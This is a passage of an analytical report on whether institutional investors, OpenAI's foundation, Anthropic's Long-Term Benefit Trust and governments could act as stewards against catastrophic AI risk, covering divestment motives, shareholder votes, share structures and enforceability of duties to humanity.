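In *Financing Our Final Hour*, Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024) ask whether the reasons for divesting from fossil fuels also apply to other catastrophes, from those that kill a tenth of humanity to extinction. The chapter comes from the Cambridge centre that published the *Cambridge Principles*, and Quigley is one of its five authors. They think investors matter because a few companies create much of the danger. They cite a count in which companies were running 39 of the 72 projects that aimed to build machines able to match an average adult at economically useful mental work.

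They find six motives for investors to act. Four had already appeared in campaigns on fossil fuels and nuclear weapons. They add institutional survival and universal ownership, which they say nobody had used to justify investing against catastrophic risks, though both ideas are old.

| Motive | Reasoning | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | It is wrong to fund or profit from great harm | All investors, all catastrophic risks |
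| Law | Some investors already have to consider such risks, and more may have to | Depends on the country |
| Institutional survival | A university or church meant to last forever should not help destroy the society it needs | All catastrophic risks, but only institutions of this kind |
| Profit | Responsible portfolios may earn as much as others | Depends on the issue |
| Risk avoidance | An investor can leave before new laws or lawsuits lower the price | Depends on the issue |
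| Universal ownership | Harm from one holding reaches the others | Only very diversified owners |

Kemp and colleagues regard ethics as the only motive that applies to everyone. They write that selling fossil fuel shares seems to have been financially prudent but selling tobacco shares was not, so profit can't be the general reason to sell. They also consider the case for universal ownership less clear than the older motives, partly because few campaigners have tried it.

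Two of the motives lead investors to opposite actions. An investor who wants to avoid risk sells AI shares before a crackdown, which passes the votes to a buyer who may care less, while a universal owner keeps the shares and uses the votes. The authors doubt that clever selling would help much, since nobody can escape a global catastrophe by picking the right stocks.

They propose that every institutional investor take a "Financial Hippocratic Oath" not to contribute to such risks. They say universal owners and institutions meant to last forever should also pledge to use their investments to protect the world. That pledge needs more support than the chapter gives it. A universal owner has an interest in a stable world, but the authors don't estimate what protection would cost its beneficiaries or how much of the benefit they would receive.

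### Tactics for a technology with good and bad uses

The chapter orders investors' tactics from least to most confrontational. Investors can contest a company's conduct with votes and resolutions, protest at its meetings or in court, or request new laws from governments. If those fail, they can divest, reinvest the money in something safer, or buy the company and change or close it, which the chapter calls "acquest". At the $1.5 trillion valuation in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), buying Anthropic would take most of the money in Norway's sovereign wealth fund.

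Kemp and colleagues think campaigns work best when they have an obvious villain, a better alternative to support, good organisation and investors with leverage. They rate climate change highly on all four. They rate advanced AI "mixed" for villains and alternatives, partly because the companies that do the riskiest research also do much of the safety research. They found no existing campaign on AI and rated investors' leverage "medium". These ratings are judgments, and the one for leverage looks generous. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that founders often control technology companies but reply that founders respond to public pressure. Their best example is Google's decision not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. However, Google's employees, not its shareholders, forced that decision, and in 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

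For technologies with both good and bad uses, the authors recommend starting with cooperation. Investors would draw up one watchlist of companies that might develop something dangerous and another of customers who might misuse it. They would then negotiate guidelines with the companies, which might include disclosing sensitive contracts, refusing certain customers, publishing rules for research and holding special board sessions. Investors would use the harsher tactics against companies that rejected or broke the guidelines.

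This approach suits a face-recognition company that might sell to a police state. It would do less about a developer that loses control of its own model, because that danger comes from how the company trains and tests the system, not from who buys it. Investors would need guidelines on training, testing and security, and few stewardship teams have the expertise to write them.

Two of the chapter's tests also count against pressing the leading developers to stop. Kemp and colleagues would use votes and protest only where these could change a company within perhaps five to ten years, or sooner for an urgent threat. They also see little hope of changing a company whose business depends on the dangerous activity. Microsoft could stop building the most capable models and remain a huge software company, but Anthropic would become a different business. Investors might still persuade Anthropic to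 build those models more carefully.

### What investors ask companies to do

So far, most investors who have taken a position on AI want companies to manage it well. Railpen, which invests more than £34 billion for over 350,000 members of British railway pension schemes, comes close to treating AI as a universal-owner problem. Its 2025 report with the consultancy Chronos Sustainability, *Achieving effective AI governance*, describes the fund as a universal owner with a duty to act on risks to the economy's stability over the coming decades. The report then turns to short- and medium-term risks, arguing that AI's long-term capabilities and dangers are virtually unknown.

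The report gives investors a framework with four parts for judging a company:

- **Governance:** who oversees and manages AI, and under what policies.
- **Strategy:** how AI bears on the company's business.
- **Risk management:** how the company identifies and handles AI's risks and effects, and whether it consults the people affected.
- **Performance reporting:** what it tells the public.

Railpen applies this both to companies that develop AI and to companies that only use it, a group that investors and regulators tend to neglect. It recommends that investors first work out which holdings are most exposed, then question those companies, and consider lobbying for better rules.

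Railpen's examples of financial damage are mostly risks to individual companies. Google lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a factual error, and OpenAI was fined €15 million for breaching data protection law. Neither is a good reason for a universal owner to act. If Google's shares fell because investors expected people to switch to Microsoft's search engine, a fund holding both companies lost on one and gained on the other. The framework does include wider harm, since it covers AI's effects on others, but a company could score well on all four parts and still build a system that nobody can control.

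There is a practical reason to concentrate on governance. Someone who talks to 50 companies a year can tell whether a board has assigned responsibility for AI, but can't easily judge whether a new model is safe. The same preference appears in surveys of investors:

- Sodali's *Investor expectations and company disclosures on governance of AI* reports that investors increasingly expect the same things: a board able to oversee AI, a formal policy on its ethical use, attention to AI in strategy and risk management, and disclosure that ties these together.
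- A survey by Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, found that 58 percent of investors wanted companies that use AI heavily to adopt a global framework for evaluating its risks now, according to ISS-Corporate.
- The consultancy EY interviewed stewardship leaders from investors with $55 trillion in assets in late 2025. In EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI*, they ask boards to explain who oversees AI, what training directors get and who is accountable.

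These requests are sensible, but a shareholder in a single company would also make most of them. Investors ask much the same of a bank that uses AI to screen loans as of a company training the world's most capable models. A commentator quoted in Sustainable Investor expected institutions to press companies to adopt AI sooner than to govern it. Sodali's findings suggest that this was too pessimistic, though they don't show how hard investors press.

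*The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors and on 60 interviews. The investors came from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia, and most worked in stewardship teams that deal with listed companies. The researchers asked them what real-world aims investors could pursue, what specific actions they could take, and what would help them do so. The study began from the observation that people who work on AI governance pay little attention to investors.

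The participants know better than most what a shareholder can get from a company. But people who do stewardship for a living are likely to be more interested in it than the colleagues who decide what to buy, so their views aren't a guide to how the average investor behaves. Most of them also dealt with listed shares while Anthropic was still private, so they had no shareholder vote at one of the leading AI developers. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) describes a related project on how AI might cause parts of the financial system to fail. That wider harm would certainly affect investors' portfolios.

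### Shareholder proposals on AI

Investors have supported shareholder proposals on AI more than those on most other social and environmental subjects. In *AI in the Boardroom*, the American campaign group Majority Action counted 18 AI proposals that went to a vote in 2025. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) reports that eight of them won more than 20 percent of independent shareholders' votes, and five of those more than 30 percent. Sodali finds that no AI proposal has passed yet, but that AI proposals get nearly twice the support of comparable proposals on other environmental, social and governance subjects. Sustainalytics' *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (2025) also finds unusually strong support, and large differences in how investors vote.

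A 2024 proposal for Apple to disclose more about its use of AI won 37.5 percent of the vote, one of the best results for an AI proposal. Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet asked the companies to report on what they were doing about misinformation from generative AI. Such misinformation mostly harms people other than Meta's shareholders, but a report on it costs the company little. By comparison, the Shareholder Commons' proposals on companies' externalities averaged 11 percent. AI proposals may do better because investors can support them for the company's sake.

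The result of a vote also depends on who holds the shares with the most votes.

| Company | Who controls shareholder votes |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft | Nobody: each share has one vote and no holder has a majority |
| Alphabet | Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together have just over half the votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who has a majority of the votes |

Suppose founders hold 52 percent of the votes and oppose a proposal that 30 percent of the other votes support. The proposal gets 14 percent overall. Even if every other shareholder supported it, it would get 48 percent and fail. At Microsoft or Amazon, the three big index managers and a few dozen other institutions could pass the same proposal, though it would usually be only advisory.

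Outside votes can still matter at a company its founder controls, because a board that sees most independent shareholders oppose it may worry about its reputation or the share price. But those shareholders have to persuade the founder, whom they can't threaten to replace.

### What buyers of Anthropic's shares can decide

Anthropic's public shareholders have even less control. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, describes five classes of stock. The public can buy only Class A, which has one vote per share.

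A single Class F share, held by an entity owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elect a majority of the directors. The founders' votes determine who fills the remaining seats. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

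The one exception is that if most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, it follows the split among Class A votes, which would then decide the matter. The special share disappears if fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days. Outside investors might therefore gain influence if the founders disagree or leave.

Before the listing, universal owners had an indirect stake through Amazon and Google, which own Class N shares. These have the same economic rights as Class A shares but almost no votes. Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI has likewise given Microsoft's shareholders an interest in a company they don't control. A non-profit foundation has appointed the directors of OpenAI's business since the 2025 restructuring.

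Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Its directors could therefore give up profit to protect others without the legal trouble that Exxon's directors would face. Delaware law also lets shareholders sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the company's other duties. Shareholders of a private company need 2 percent of the shares to sue, which at Anthropic's valuation would be worth about $30 billion. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so Anthropic's listing gave thousands of institutions a right that hardly anyone had before. They would rarely win, because directors meet their duty if they make an informed, disinterested decision that some sensible person could approve.

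Investors have accepted weak voting rights elsewhere. In data that Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, shares in such companies have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in technology companies with a single class have trailed slightly. This record helps explain why funds that object to such structures keep buying the shares. It doesn't prove that weak voting rights cause good returns, since founders of the most sought-after companies can demand the most control.

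### Refusing the money

An investor without votes can still refuse to invest. Kemp and colleagues argue that investors have the most influence when a company raises new money, including when it first lists. AI developers look more vulnerable to this than oil companies. Exxon can pay for its wells out of profits, whereas Anthropic has just raised $81.3 billion. The banks that stopped lending to coal had some effect because power companies needed their loans.

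Anthropic's listing shows how hard it would be to make an investor boycott of AI work. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares went on sale at $83 and opened at $111.50. At the opening price, the roughly 980 million shares in the offering were worth about $109 billion, $28 billion more than buyers had paid for them. A first-day price can mislead, because only 5 or 6 percent of the company had been sold to the public. Even so, if a few large pension funds had stayed away, other investors would have taken their place. A boycott would need far more capital than any coalition of cautious funds controls.

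*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a study of who could slow the most advanced AI, is much more hopeful about investors. It compares the owners of capital to Parliament, whose oldest power over the Crown was to refuse it money. But Parliament could use that power because nobody else could grant the taxes, and a pension fund has no such monopoly on capital.

The study puts more weight on trustees' "fiduciary exposure". It argues that a trustee who held a publicly known risk and failed to price it can't later claim that nobody knew. Anthropic's own filing now makes that excuse harder to use. Yet, as with climate change, a trustee can price the risk without reducing it. A member who sued would struggle to prove a loss, and after the worst outcome no lawsuit would be possible. The threat of being sued may lead trustees to keep better minutes and ask more questions, but it gives them little reason to press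 a developer to slow down.

Financial pressure can also push a developer toward more risk. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), an announcement of a report for the AI Now Institute, compares the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies have done. Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, concludes that structures meant to balance profit with wider responsibilities can't withstand financial pressure, and that planned stock market listings increase it. If that is right, even shareholders with almost no votes influence a developer, because it needs a high share price to raise money and pay staff in shares. That influence favours growth unless investors value a company less when it takes risks with other people's safety.

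Pressuring a single developer would also lead to leakage. If Anthropic slowed down, customers could go to OpenAI or Google, or to Chinese developers that American and European funds can barely influence. A universal owner could press all the AI developers in its portfolio to slow down together, which would limit leakage among them but risk an antitrust suit like the one Texas brought over coal.

### Why share prices ignore extinction

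Investors show little sign of valuing AI companies lower because of the risk of human extinction. In September 2026, shortly before the listing, Anthropic insiders spoke publicly about their fear that AI could escape control and destroy humanity. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, S&P analyst Naveen Sarma said no when asked whether investors cared. He said that whether a company might end civilization doesn't usually come up in meetings.

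Investors can buy AI shares without believing that the risk of human extinction is zero. Someone choosing between Anthropic shares and government bonds would get nothing from either if humanity died out, so that risk gives no financial reason to prefer the bonds. The choice depends only on what happens if people survive, and AI shares do very well in many of those futures. Investors can therefore price AI companies rationally in financial terms while giving almost no weight to the risk that those companies cause extinction, so a high share price is not evidence that AI is safe.

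AI's dangers may even attract investors. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Axios that investors are focused on the revenue opportunity, and that a company selling shares wants attention on AI's risks. If AI is dangerous enough that companies and governments must buy more of it to defend themselves, the danger creates demand for the product, whereas oil companies get no comparable benefit from a warmer climate.

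Other investors saw risks, though mostly to their own money. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer of Siebert, worried less about the end of humanity than about a failure like CrowdStrike's faulty software update, which wiped out a good part of that company's market value. Paul Kedrosky said that investors' views varied widely, and that some feared talk of doom could lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute their own holdings. These few interviews can't establish what all investors think, but they are consistent with the first day's trading.

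Axios concludes that existential risk is hard to hedge and that an investor can do little about it. A universal owner would agree that the risk is hard to hedge, but would see that as a reason to try to reduce it. Whether it can depends on its leverage, which is weak at companies that founders, trusts and foundations control.

### Asking for rules

Investors can lobby for regulation without having votes at Anthropic, and a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors in the same country. Railpen recommends such lobbying, partly because it thinks regulation is falling behind. It supports rules that help companies exploit AI, but regrets that governments at the Paris summit in February 2025 put innovation ahead of safety. Investors who asked for rules would have support, since PRI reports a strong appetite for better AI regulation, particularly in the Global South, as a way to build trust.

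Investors have to decide what they want before they lobby. In October 2026 a coalition with more than $11 trillion in assets published its expectations of companies, which cover AI principles and policies, board oversight, evidence that companies carry out their policies, and assessments of AI's effects. Caldecott welcomes the statement but points out that it does not address the questions on which investors disagree, such as who should pay when AI replaces workers.

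Caldecott's research group lists fifteen such questions. Five are about the most advanced AI, including whether governments should slow its progress and whether developers should have to submit to independent audits. The group also describes seven typical positions. Supporters of "safety first" put preventing catastrophe and loss of control above everything else, while supporters of "growth first" see moving too slowly as the main danger. Supporters of "capital discipline" worry most that investment has run far ahead of returns. All three groups could sign the October statement, but they would want different laws.

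## Bodies charged with holding AI for humanity

Shareholders have little power over OpenAI and Anthropic, because a foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and a trust elects most of Anthropic's. The foundation must use its power for its mission of benefiting all humanity, while the trust has to balance the public's interests with those of investors. Their powers and purposes make the two bodies the closest existing examples of a steward of AI, a body that controls advanced AI and is charged with using that control for all humanity.

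A full steward would have the final say over whether to train, release or shut down the most capable models. It would also need control of the model files and the computers that run them, because a company can ignore a body that only gives advice. It would have a duty to use this power for everyone alive, and arguably for people not yet born, without favouring investors or any one country. Someone outside the body would need to be able to enforce that duty in court.

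Courts have long had trouble with trusts that nobody can enforce, and a trust for humanity has this weakness. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman had left the rest of her estate to a bishop to spend on whatever benevolent and generous purposes he chose. The English court held that the trust failed because it had no particular beneficiary for whom a judge could enforce it.

There are two main ways round the problem. If the purpose is charitable, a public official, usually a state attorney general in the United States, can sue on the public's behalf. Delaware and some other places also allow a "purpose trust", which has an aim instead of beneficiaries, and let its founders name the people who can enforce it. OpenAI relies on charity law, and Anthropic uses a purpose trust.

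### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It committed to using any influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or concentrate power too much. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

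OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any project that shares its values and takes safety seriously if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The aim is to avoid a late race that leaves no time for safety precautions. Two developers who are nearly tied may each skip months of testing for fear that the other will, but if one drops out, the other has time to be careful.

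The promise is weaker than it looks because OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to success, and the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. A third developer could also keep racing. In 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omit the promise, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* adds that OpenAI replaced many of its own commitments with suggestions for the whole industry. The 2018 Charter is still on OpenAI's website, so it is unclear which text the company would follow if a rival came close.

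### The 2025 restructuring

In 2024 OpenAI planned to free its business from control by its nonprofit parent. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included former employees, objected in *An Open Letter* to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The coalition argued that the nonprofit's directors owe a special fiduciary duty to the public, its beneficiary, and that giving up control would breach that duty. Under pressure from both states, OpenAI kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control and turned the business into a public benefit corporation.

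Delaware was involved because its attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. In OpenAI's case, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Only voters in Delaware, which has about a million people, elect the attorney general.

Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on similar conditions. California's are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI that neither side can end alone:

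- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits or any other interest.
- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.
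- California gets 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change in who controls the company or in the company's mission.

The rule on OpenAI's safety decisions is stricter than the ordinary law for public benefit corporations, whose directors weigh profit against the public good. If a dangerous model would earn $5 billion, OpenAI's directors may not count that money in favour of releasing it, though directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could.

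But the agreement doesn't define the boundary between safety and commercial questions. Whether to buy more computers to beat a rival is plausibly both. And because the mission is to make AGI benefit everyone, a director who thought delay would cause deaths could approve a risky release without considering money at all.

The foundation also has a financial interest in the company's growth. It owns about a quarter of the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Index.vn reported that private trades in April 2026 valued OpenAI at around $850 billion, which would make the foundation's stake worth about $210 billion. If halting a model lowered the company's value by 5 percent, the foundation would lose more than $10 billion that it could have spent on charity.

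The conditions require only two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, so most may sit on both. In an October 2025 Philadelphia Inquirer article, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but the aftermath, on balance, supports Weissman's doubt. Altman was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left the board.

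OpenAI's public statements don't always match its legal duties. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI dropped all mention of safety from its mission statement when it restructured. The omission matters less than it seems to, because the agreement with California ties the mission to the foundation's certificate of incorporation, and the safety committee keeps its powers whatever the mission statement says.

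The Charter's line about a fiduciary duty to humanity now has some legal backing, because under the agreement the foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to the foundation, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". An attorney general could also cite the Charter's promise to stop competing in court, since OpenAI agreed to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission. But a judge would struggle to enforce a promise that depends so heavily on OpenAI's own assessment of its rivals.

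### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor of OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. He claimed that they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the nonprofit into a business. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the foundation (Michigan Public, 2026). He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations were unconditional, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

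In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors unanimously rejected Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI in less than two hours. The jury was only advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its verdict. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the claims failed because Musk had missed a three-year deadline.

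The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The case therefore left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

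Musk sued as a donor, so even a win would not have given the rest of humanity a right to sue. The attorneys general are better placed to sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has ten years under state law to bring a claim over a charitable trust, and he reserved all his rights in the agreement with OpenAI.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic justifies its trust by pointing to externalities, as universal owners do. It argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it affects them, but the general public can't. Ordinary corporate governance therefore serves the public worse as a company's externalities grow, and Anthropic thought the externalities of AI might be larger than any before. Universal owners hope that shareholders' other investments will make them care about such harm. Anthropic instead gave power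 over its board to people with no financial stake in the company.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, describes a trust whose five trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. At first the trustees could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and their share was to grow into a majority as time passed and the company raised more money. By October 2026 they had the right to fill four of seven board seats.

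Anthropic's trust has no beneficiaries. Its purpose is to make sure the company combines profit with its mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The trustees must therefore respect investors' interests even on questions of safety, where OpenAI's directors must ignore them.

The trustees can't order Anthropic to halt a model themselves. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but it seems able to do so only through the directors it elects. The trust also receives advance notice of certain major actions. These include handing over a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops.

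Even the trust's majority on the board isn't secure. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left the trust with three directors out of six, who could not outvote the others because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties.

Anthropic expects the trust to deal mainly with extreme events. The trustees might, for example, make sure the company's leaders test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed first. But Anthropic's original terms also let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, though the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that stockholders might be able to override the trust on terms Anthropic had kept secret.

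Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus disclosed a class of employee shares, Class E, that votes only on limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

Some check on the trustees is sensible, because they choose their own successors, and without one nobody else could remove them if they made serious mistakes. But founders and employees hold large amounts of Anthropic stock, so they are among those who would have the most to lose if the trust slowed the company down.

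Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its membership gives that view some support. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, was one of the first trustees but has since left. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, was joining. Bernanke has extensive experience of systemic risk, but in finance rather than AI.

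The trust's purpose also doesn't mention dangers that other developers create. Mowshowitz reads the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, since the company wants most such measures to apply to the whole industry.

The trust agreement also limits who can enforce the trustees' duties. Morley and colleagues name only the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough. These stockholders would have a financial reason to sue trustees who were too cautious, but would often have little wish to sue trustees who neglected safety, and the people endangered by that neglect could not sue at all. Anthropic's trust isn't a charity, so it has no obvious equivalent of the Delaware attorney general.

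### Governments as trustees

A government can restrict or ban an AI model it doesn't own, which no foundation can do. Some international lawyers argue that governments already hold their power in trust for people everywhere.

In "Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity" (2013), Eyal Benvenisti compares today's states to families in a crowded apartment building. The traditional idea of sovereignty suited owners of large, separate estates, whose choices seldom affected their neighbours. Because states' choices now often affect foreigners, Benvenisti argues, governments should take foreigners' interests into account even when no treaty requires it. This modest duty requires a government to give outsiders a hearing and to accommodate them where this burdens its own people little or not at all, but the government may otherwise put its own people first.

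In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent argue that each state is a fiduciary for the people under its authority. A state rules people who never individually agreed to it, much as a parent has authority over a child, so its power is legitimate only if it acts on their behalf. In their view, states are also joint fiduciaries for humanity, because international law divides the earth among them and that division has to be justifiable to everyone. They use this theory to explain human rights and states' duties to refugees.

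The most serious objection is that a government can't be loyal to both its citizens and everyone else. A country that hosts the leading AI companies receives much of the profit from faster development, while people everywhere share the risk of a catastrophe. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that a public fiduciary owes fairness to all its beneficiaries, not exclusive loyalty to one. That standard works among citizens of one state, but it doesn't settle how much a government should sacrifice for foreigners.

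Critics can also object that humanity never appointed these trustees. This doesn't defeat the theory, because parents and guardians have fiduciary duties without the consent of their children or wards. But there is a historical reason for caution. In 1919 the founders of the League of Nations called rule over former German and Ottoman territories a "sacred trust of civilisation", and the victors of the First World War took control of them. A government that controlled advanced AI in humanity's name could use similar language to justify dominating other countries.

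A narrower duty already binds governments, which must take reasonable care to prevent activities on their territory, including those of private companies, from seriously harming other countries. In the *Trail Smelter* case, which ended in 1941, arbitrators held Canada responsible after fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia damaged farmland in Washington State. But the farmers couldn't bring the case themselves. The United States brought it for them, and the arbitrators could decide it only because Canada had agreed to take part.

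### Who could go to court

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust | Governments as trustees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named beneficiaries | All humanity | None, only a purpose | Their own people and, more weakly, everyone else |
| Power over development | Appoints directors and can halt OpenAI's releases | Elects a majority of directors | Can restrict any developer on their territory |
| Duty toward risks created by others | A promise to help a safer rival, hard to enforce | None stated | A binding duty to take care that activities on their territory don't seriously harm other countries |
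| Financial conflicts | Owns about a quarter of the company | None for trustees, but founders and employees own stock | Jobs, taxes and national advantage |
| Who can sue | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | The company and large long-term stockholders | Other states, usually only with the government's consent |

Suppose a teacher in Kenya has good evidence that OpenAI is about to release a model that could help someone start a pandemic. She is one of the foundation's legal beneficiaries, but she can't sue it. She could write to Jennings or Bonta, but neither would have to act.

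Both attorneys general also answer to their own voters. Bonta's agreement with OpenAI puts the company's economic benefit to California at more than $1 billion a year and commits the company to keeping its headquarters there. If the model were Anthropic's, nobody would be responsible for enforcing the trust on her behalf. Kenya could protest to the United States, but it probably couldn't take the dispute to an international court without American consent.

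Even a willing attorney general might learn of the danger too late. California is entitled to notice of changes in OpenAI's control or mission and to quarterly meetings with senior staff, but the agreement doesn't require OpenAI to warn the state before it releases a model. Damages would be of little use after a catastrophe, so a lawsuit would have to stop the release. Most of the people with the evidence to support that lawsuit would work at OpenAI.

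## Whether the argument binds a steward of AI

This section considers a hypothetical steward of AI with the powers that OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust lack. It has the final say over training and release, controls the model files and the computers, and owes an enforceable duty to everyone alive. Under the universal-owner argument, a pension fund must act against harm to the whole economy if its members would gain more than they paid. Nobody appears to have applied the argument's five premises to such a steward, so the comparison below is this report's own analysis, and most of its figures are illustrative.

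### A portfolio with nobody outside it

The premise of breadth is stronger for a steward of AI than for a universal owner. Norway's fund owns small stakes in about 7,100 companies but no part of a Nigerian smallholding, while the steward serves the smallholder as fully as it serves shareholders.

A steward of AI would lack a pension fund's best excuse for leaving the work to others, because everyone who gained from the steward's campaign would be one of its beneficiaries. In the earlier example, a $20 million campaign would add $1 billion in value, but a fund with 1 percent of the market could count only $10 million of that. The steward would count all of it. By the same logic, two stewards that both served humanity faithfully would have no reason to race each other. If they raced anyway, at least one of them must think the other is careless or must also be serving someone else.

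The steward's exposure is also greater, because lives count as well as returns. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saved the $2 trillion fund an expected $2 billion at most. The same cut saves an expected 8 million lives among the steward's beneficiaries. The steward must also count harms that make shareholders richer, such as an economy in which AI companies prosper and most people lose their livelihoods. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. If extinction is worse because it also prevents whatever later generations would have done, the steward has even more to lose.

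A steward of AI has almost no way to escape the risk. A pension fund can buy AI shares as partial insurance against AI's effects on wages, but nobody can move humanity's interests somewhere that AI doesn't reach. The steward could stockpile vaccines or strengthen computer networks, which would help after an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack, but probably not after people had lost control of a system more capable than they are.

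### When the trustee runs the plant

A universal owner has to influence what other people do, whereas a steward of AI may create the danger itself. Suppose a pension trustee also ran a chemical plant next to the members' homes. Poisoning the members would breach an ordinary duty not to endanger the people one serves, and the trustee wouldn't need a theory of diversified ownership to know that.

Kemp and colleagues write that institutional investors have a duty not to put their stakeholders at undue risk, including from global catastrophes that the investors can influence. This duty is a stretch for a fund with a small stake in Microsoft, because the fund's shares contribute so little to the danger, but for a body that decides whether to train an AI model, it simply describes what care requires. The word "undue" still leaves room for judgment, because prudence allows some risk for a large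 enough benefit.

But the ordinary duty covers only the steward's own conduct, and the universal-owner argument adds a duty toward risks created by others. Suppose the steward's models are safe, but a rival is two months from releasing one that could help people design new pathogens. The steward's beneficiaries could die of the resulting disease no matter who released the model. An owner of the whole market cares about the total damage, not which holding caused it, and by the same reasoning the steward should care about the total risk from AI.

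A steward of AI could have a similar duty without the universal-owner argument. A parent has to keep a child out of traffic as well as drive carefully, and a steward's founders could write protection against outside dangers into its purpose. The universal-owner argument is still useful for deciding how far the steward should go, because it provides a test of whether a measure lowers total risk enough to justify its cost. Under that test, the steward may not have to hold back if doing so would only make room for others.

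The fifth premise, duty, therefore has a different basis for a steward of AI than for a pension trustee. A trustee's duty to act depends on financial benefit to members, and the directors of the companies involved owe their loyalty to others, not to those members. The steward's purpose already includes its beneficiaries' survival, and it directs its own engineers, so it doesn't have to ask a board to accept a loss.

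### What rivals put back

Net gain is the premise most likely to fail. Suppose AI brings a 5 percent risk of human extinction in total, and the steward's share is a quarter of it, or 1.25 percentage points. If the steward stops and rivals replace 80 percent of the work it gives up, its restraint removes

1.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.25 percentage points.

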